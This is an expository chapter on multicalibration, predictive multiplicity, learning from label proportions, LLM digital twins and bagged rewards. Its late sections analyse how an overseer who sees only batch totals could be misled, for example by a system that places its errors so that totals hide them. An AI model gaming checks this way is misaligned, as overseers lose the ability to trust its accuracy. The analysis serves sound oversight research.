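Two predictors can pass the same tests and still disagree about individuals. Suppose half of all people smoke, half have high blood pressure, and the two are unrelated. The risk of a disease is 10% with neither factor, 50% with one and 90% with both. Model 1 uses only smoking and predicts 70% for smokers and 30% for nonsmokers. Model 2 does the same with blood pressure. Both are calibrated, and if the pattern is the same for men and women, both are multicalibrated on those groups. They have the same squared error, but their predictions differ by 40 percentage points for half the population.

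Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, showed that such a disagreement always contains the means to improve at least one of the models. Their procedure, with a threshold ε for disagreement and a share ρ of the population, is:

1. Find the people for whom the predictions differ by more than ε, and stop if they make up less than a share ρ of the population.
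2. Divide them into those for whom model 1 predicts more and those for whom model 2 does.
3. In each part, measure the gap between the average outcome and each model's average prediction. Choose the part and the model for which the part's mass times the squared gap is largest.
4. Add the gap to that model's predictions in that part, and return to step 1.

At least one part contains half of the disagreement, so its mass is at least ρ/2. The models' averages there differ by more than ε, so at least one model's average is more than ε/2 from the average outcome. As with multicalibration, correcting that model lowers its squared error by the part's mass times the squared gap, which is at least ρε²/8 here. The finite-sample proof requires rounding the corrections, which leaves a reduction of at least ρε²/16. For ρ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and two models with squared errors of at most 0.25, the procedure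 ends within 16,000 corrections.

In the example it needs only four steps. They correctly give a 50% risk to everyone with exactly one risk factor, and afterwards the models agree about everybody. But both still predict 70% for people with both factors, whose risk is 90%, and 30% for people with neither, whose risk is 10%. Each step moves a model closer to the truth, but the steps stop once the models agree, and Roth and colleagues say explicitly that they guarantee agreement, not truth.

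Both sides have to accept the same data, and neither may have trained on it. They need on the order of 1/(ρ³ε²) instances, however complex the models are. Ignoring constants and logarithms, bringing the disagreement below 10% of the population with ρ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1 takes 800,000 instances, which is more than most hospitals have. Roth and colleagues call this amount remarkably little, since estimating a single average for 5% of the population to the same precision already takes about 2,000.

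The procedure also leaves some people without a settled prediction. For these, Roth and colleagues suggest consulting a panel of experts or using whichever prediction is more favorable to the person, which is practical as long as there are few such cases. The corrected models may also no longer be of the original type. For example, two linear models can turn into a linear model with a list of exceptions, so allowing only linear models would bring the disagreement back.

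### Evidence from practice

Correcting a trained model requires data that could have gone into training it. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which, on some benchmarks, setting data aside for a multicalibration step gave worse multicalibration than ordinary methods such as isotonic regression, which adjusts all predictions with a single rising curve. In theory, training alone may be enough because every correction lowers the squared error. If a network is flexible enough to represent its own corrected version, a network with the lowest possible error has nothing left to correct. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) develops this connection.

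Experience at Meta points the other way. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a system that repeatedly fits boosted decision trees to the remaining errors. The system runs on hundreds of Meta's models and produces over a million predictions per second. In live comparisons, it did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. Platt scaling fits one logistic curve to all scores, so it can't correct errors that differ between groups. These results do not show whether a better-trained model would have needed the correction. In *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) proved that the multicalibration error of such methods on the training data shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T over T rounds. Their experiments also showed that training has to stop early, with held-out data used to decide when.

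The same problem arises when a language model attaches a confidence to an answer, with the outcome being whether the answer is correct. In a preregistered study, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that confidence exceeds accuracy on average. Lowering every confidence to correct for this can worsen calibration for particular groups of questions. One common method samples several answers and treats agreement among them as confidence. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) points out that a model that can give several correct answers will vary between them, which in one example lowers its estimated confidence to 0.3 although its accuracy is unchanged.

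Language is another such grouping. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) studies calibration in eight model families and more than 100 languages. It suggests that confidence scores from a network's last layer are less well calibrated because English dominates the training data, and it tests a method that chooses layers for each language. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies multicalibration directly to the problem. All such corrections need enough answers marked right or wrong in every group.

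## Models that match aggregate statistics but get individual cases wrong

Multicalibration uses individual outcomes to correct a predictor. Without those outcomes, a model can match every known total and still be wrong about many individuals, or even all of them.

### Two ways to match a total

Suppose a bag of 100 instances has 50 positives, and a classifier labels exactly 50 instances positive. If j of those labels go to negative instances, the classifier also misses j positives, so 100 − 2j of its labels are correct. The classifier matches the bag's proportion for every j from 0 to 50, so its accuracy can be any even percentage from 0% to 100%.

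Less balanced bags leave less room for such errors. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers that match the total exactly.

| Positives in a bag of 100 | Lowest possible accuracy | Average accuracy if the positive labels go to random members |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 50% |
| 30 | 40% | 58% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% |
| 2 | 96% | 96.1% |

The lowest accuracy possible for a classifier with no proportion error is the minimum that Yu and colleagues proved. Losses that use more than the average of a bag's outputs, such as moment matching or the likelihood of the count, do not raise this minimum, because they stay the same when the outputs are shuffled among the bag's members. One function has to fit all bags, which limits the shuffling unless the network memorizes its training data.

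A network can also match the totals by giving every member of a bag the same prediction, if the features reveal which bag an instance came from. Suppose the two clinics from earlier, with 80% and 30% sick patients, send scanned forms that show their logos. A network that outputs 0.8 for one logo and 0.3 for the other matches both proportions exactly, which minimizes the proportion loss. With a cutoff of 1/2, it classifies 75% of patients correctly without having learned anything about the disease, compared with the 84% that is possible using the blood marker alone.

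Testing on held-out bags from the same clinics doesn't expose this shortcut, because the logos predict the proportions in those bags too. Training the network to match how often two members are both positive, as well as the average, hardly helps when bags are large. In a bag of 100 with 50 positives, two different members chosen at random are both positive with probability 0.2475, and a network that outputs 0.5 for everybody implies 0.25. Individual outcomes would reveal the problem, since patients with a high marker value are sick more often than the network predicts. Assigning patients to bags at random prevents the shortcut because no feature then reveals the bag, unless the network memorizes the bags.

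### Equally accurate models that disagree

Accuracy is an aggregate too, so two models with the same accuracy can be right about different people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) illustrates this with 100 points, 25 at each corner of a square. The points at two opposite corners are positive and those at the other two are negative. No straight line can separate the two classes, and the four best linear classifiers each get a different corner wrong. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, and every point gets conflicting labels from some pair.

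They call this *predictive multiplicity* and measure it in two ways. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that could change if a nearly equally accurate model replaced the chosen one, and *ambiguity* is the share of people whose prediction at least one such model would change. In the example these are 50% and 100%. Two classifiers with yes-or-no outputs can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so the discrepancy is at most

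2R + ε,

where R is the error rate of the best model and ε is the extra error allowed in its competitors. For models with 10% error, this is about 20%.

On a dataset about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, a model 1% less accurate than the best one gave different predictions for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which such model was chosen. Models whose yes-or-no predictions agree can still assign different risks. In an example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), two classifiers estimate the same person's risk as 9.3% and 40.0%.

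These are worst cases, and models trained in practice may agree much more. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons between 2010 and 2019. They searched for simple scoring rules that were about as accurate as the best one and had similar error rates across groups. These rules agreed substantially more often than the theoretical minimum. Singh and Castillo suggest giving each inmate the lowest risk that any of the rules assigns. But agreement is not evidence of accuracy, because rules with the same features and training data can make the same mistakes.

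Language models show the same pattern on multiple-choice tests. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models' answers to the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Models of similar accuracy gave different answers to 16–66% of the questions. Among models with more than 60% accuracy, the range was 16–38%. The maximum possible disagreement falls as accuracy rises, so these figures don't apply to models that answer nearly every question correctly.

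Such differences can change the result of a study that uses a model to label its data. Yang and Wang simulated a treatment with a true effect of 1.0 and three labelers. One was 85% accurate with random errors and gave an estimate of 0.62. The other two were about 94% accurate, but their errors depended on who had received the treatment, and they gave estimates of 0.37 and 1.43. In a real trial of a reading program, Yang and Wang had eight language models score the pupils' essays. The models' scores gave estimated effects from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from human graders.

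### Language models as survey respondents

Some researchers and companies use language models in place of survey participants. A *digital twin* is a language model whose prompt describes one real person, so its answers can be compared with that person's question by question. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and preferences. They then ran 19 new preregistered studies with 1,784 of these people and gave the same questions to the twins, for a total of 164 outcomes.

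They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, with distance expressed as a share of the scale's length. For each outcome, they also computed the correlation between the two sets of answers across people.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
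| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins' accuracy was 0.748, but a model that knew nothing about the person came within 0.014 of it. The twins were better at ranking people than at reproducing their answers, though the correlation was weak, at 0.2. They also differed less from each other than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The group averages were only roughly right, typically off by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error of a survey of about ten people.

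Separating each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it shows why accuracy is a poor test. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reports that the same twins' average answers had a correlation of 0.77 with the human averages across 133 questions, but the twins explained only 4.4% of the variance in people's deviations. On three other datasets, the figures were 1.8%, 5.3% and 10.8%. Predicting the other participants' average answer for each person was more accurate than the language model on all four datasets.

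In one of the datasets, participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variance in their deviations was stable rather than noise. Most of this stable part was specific to the question, such as a person's unusual dislike of one food. The model recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

Ahn and colleagues also examined two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on human answers. In one, fine-tuning raised the typical spread of answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread but cut the recovered question-specific signal by more than half. In the other, this signal fell by about nine tenths. Individual predictions therefore did not become more accurate when the distribution became more realistic.

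In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) asked whether LLM digital twins could replace some participants in an experiment. They used 12 classic experiments, each with two conditions, and measured how well twins predicted who would answer above or below the average for their condition. In an experiment on how wording affects choices, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations for humans and 0.94 for twins, but the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers within each condition was 0.003. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. The strongest, 0.26, came from an experiment in which the twins' average effect had the wrong sign.

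Statistical methods can correct a model's predictions with a sample of real answers, but the precision they gain depends on the individual correlation ρ. Even with unlimited twins, the variance falls by at most a fraction ρ². Making up for 10% fewer participants therefore requires a ρ of about 0.32, which none of the experiments reached.

Better models improve group estimates more than individual predictions. In a further test on political attitudes, GPT-5.4 roughly halved GPT-4.1-mini's average error on group differences, from 44.8 to 23.3 points, but the individual correlation rose only from 0.19 to 0.22.

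The best evidence for twins comes from an earlier study that built them from long interviews. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), twins built from interviews alone scored 0.83 on a large US social survey, where 1 means matching people's answers as well as people matched their own when asked again. Twins built from demographic data alone scored 0.74, so rich personal data can help, but Ahn and colleagues point out that the study did not compare its twins with a model that gives everybody the average answer.

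### An overseer who can verify only totals

The overseer of an AI system may know how many answers in a batch are correct but not which ones. For example, a testing service might return only a score, or a company might be able to count complaints but not trace them to individual answers. Predicting which answers are correct from these totals is an LLP problem with correctness as the label. An instance x is a question with the system's answer, y is 1 if the answer is correct, a bag is a batch, and η(x) is the probability that an answer with features x is correct.

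Suppose each batch contains 20 answers and 90% of all answers are correct. A typical batch then has 18 correct answers, and the two errors could be in any of 190 pairs of positions. A checker that flags two answers at random will catch an average of 0.2 errors. About 12% of batches are entirely correct, and in those the total shows that every answer is correct. At 99% accuracy, 82% of batches would be entirely correct, so totals give more information about individual answers as accuracy improves.

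The overseer can learn which kinds of answers are unreliable by using the stand-in label kα − (k − 1)p, which here is the number of correct answers in the batch minus 17.1. Suppose half of the answers are short facts, 98% correct, and half are long calculations, 82% correct. Batches that contain a given short fact average 18.08 correct answers, and those that contain a given calculation average 17.92. Measuring the 16-point gap between the two kinds with a standard error of 8 points takes the totals of about 52 batches, or 1,040 answers. Marking 52 single answers, 26 of each kind, would give the same precision, so totals are useful only if counting the correct answers in a batch of 20 takes no more work than marking one answer.

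Even a perfect estimate of η would not show which calculations are wrong. Without other features that distinguish correct calculations from wrong ones, it would give each calculation an 82% chance of being correct.

The overseer could do much better by choosing the groups, as in the coin-weighing problem. When a batch has two errors, the overseer can find both by repeatedly splitting the batch in half, which takes at most nine more totals. The rest of this section therefore concerns an overseer who gets only one total per batch.

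### When the batches are not random

The stand-in label is correct on average only if the other answers in the batch are unrelated to the answer being labeled. The overseer can ensure this by storing all the answers first, shuffling them with random numbers the system can't access, and then splitting them into batches. An answer's batch then doesn't depend on its wording or on when the system wrote it.

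The method fails if the system has access to the whole batch when it produces its answers. Suppose it makes exactly two errors in every batch of 20, always in long calculations. If half of the answers are calculations, the calculations are 80% correct and the short facts are 100% correct. But every batch has 18 correct answers, so the stand-in label is 0.9 for every answer, and adding more batches will not reveal the difference in accuracy. Training that rewarded every batch with at least 18 correct answers might produce this pattern without any intention to deceive.

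It also fails if one answer affects others in the same batch. Suppose a rare kind of answer is always correct but introduces a notation that causes errors in two later answers. Batches with such an answer have 1 + 17.1 − 2 = 16.1 correct answers on average, so its stand-in label is −1. An answer that is always wrong but affects no others gets 0, so the overseer would conclude that the correct answer is worse. Shuffling the finished answers fixes this, because the two damaged answers will almost always end up in other batches. The correct answer then gets 1 on average, though the overseer no longer learns that it caused the errors.

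Neither remedy helps with questions harder than those in the counted batches. If long, detailed answers are usually correct on school mathematics, a checker trained on those totals will also rate long, detailed answers to research problems highly, though these may usually be wrong. The totals contain no information about the harder problems, so a checker's accuracy on easier questions does not establish that it works on them. The overseer most needs a checker for questions whose correct answers are too hard to count.

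### Training on bagged rewards

Models can also be trained on totals. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, usually one after every action. Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, instead gave one reward for each sequence of consecutive actions, equal to the sum of the hidden rewards for the individual actions. They trained simulated robots to walk, run and perform similar tasks, using sequences with fixed lengths of 5 to 500 actions and sequences of varying length.

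Their method trains a neural network to predict a reward for every step. Its main loss is the squared difference between the sum of the predictions and the known total, which is proportion matching applied to sums. The robot then learns from the predicted rewards with a standard algorithm. The table compares average scores on two tasks, with sequences of 100 to 200 steps that could overlap or have gaps.

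| Training signal | Four-legged "ant" | One-legged "hopper" |
|---|---|---|
| The total, given at the end of each sequence | −3 | 329 |
| Every step gets an equal share | 369 | 3,296 |
| Predicted reward for each step | 5,168 | 3,500 |

The other methods got worse as the sequences grew longer. Equal shares of the total reward worked almost as well as predicted rewards for the hopper but failed for the ant, so how much the individual rewards matter depends on the task.

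These scores do not show that the predicted rewards are right for single steps. Tang and colleagues prove that if the predicted rewards add up to the true total in every sequence, the best behavior is the same as under the original rewards. A network could therefore move reward from one step to its neighbor without changing which behavior is best. This is harmless for a robot that only has to walk, but it would mislead an overseer who wants to know which step was wrong. To check single steps directly, Tang and colleagues compare the predicted and true rewards over one run of the hopper, where the two followed similar trends.

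Sometimes a total cannot be divided into individual contributions. *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning with Bagged Decision Times* considers a health app that makes several suggestions a day, which together affect one measure of the user's commitment to being active. Likewise, if a program passes a test only with all 20 changes in place, there is no count of individually correct changes.

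There is very little evidence on frontier AI systems. Tang and colleagues tested only simulated control tasks. The survey studies compared language models with people but did not train any model on batch totals, and most LLP experiments used image classifiers or tabular data. None of these experiments tested whether totals for batches of 20 answers can train a reliable checker for a frontier language model, or how such a model would behave if its training rewarded only the totals. Researchers could train a checker using only the totals for questions with known answers, then compare its verdicts with the individual marks, including on harder questions not used in training.
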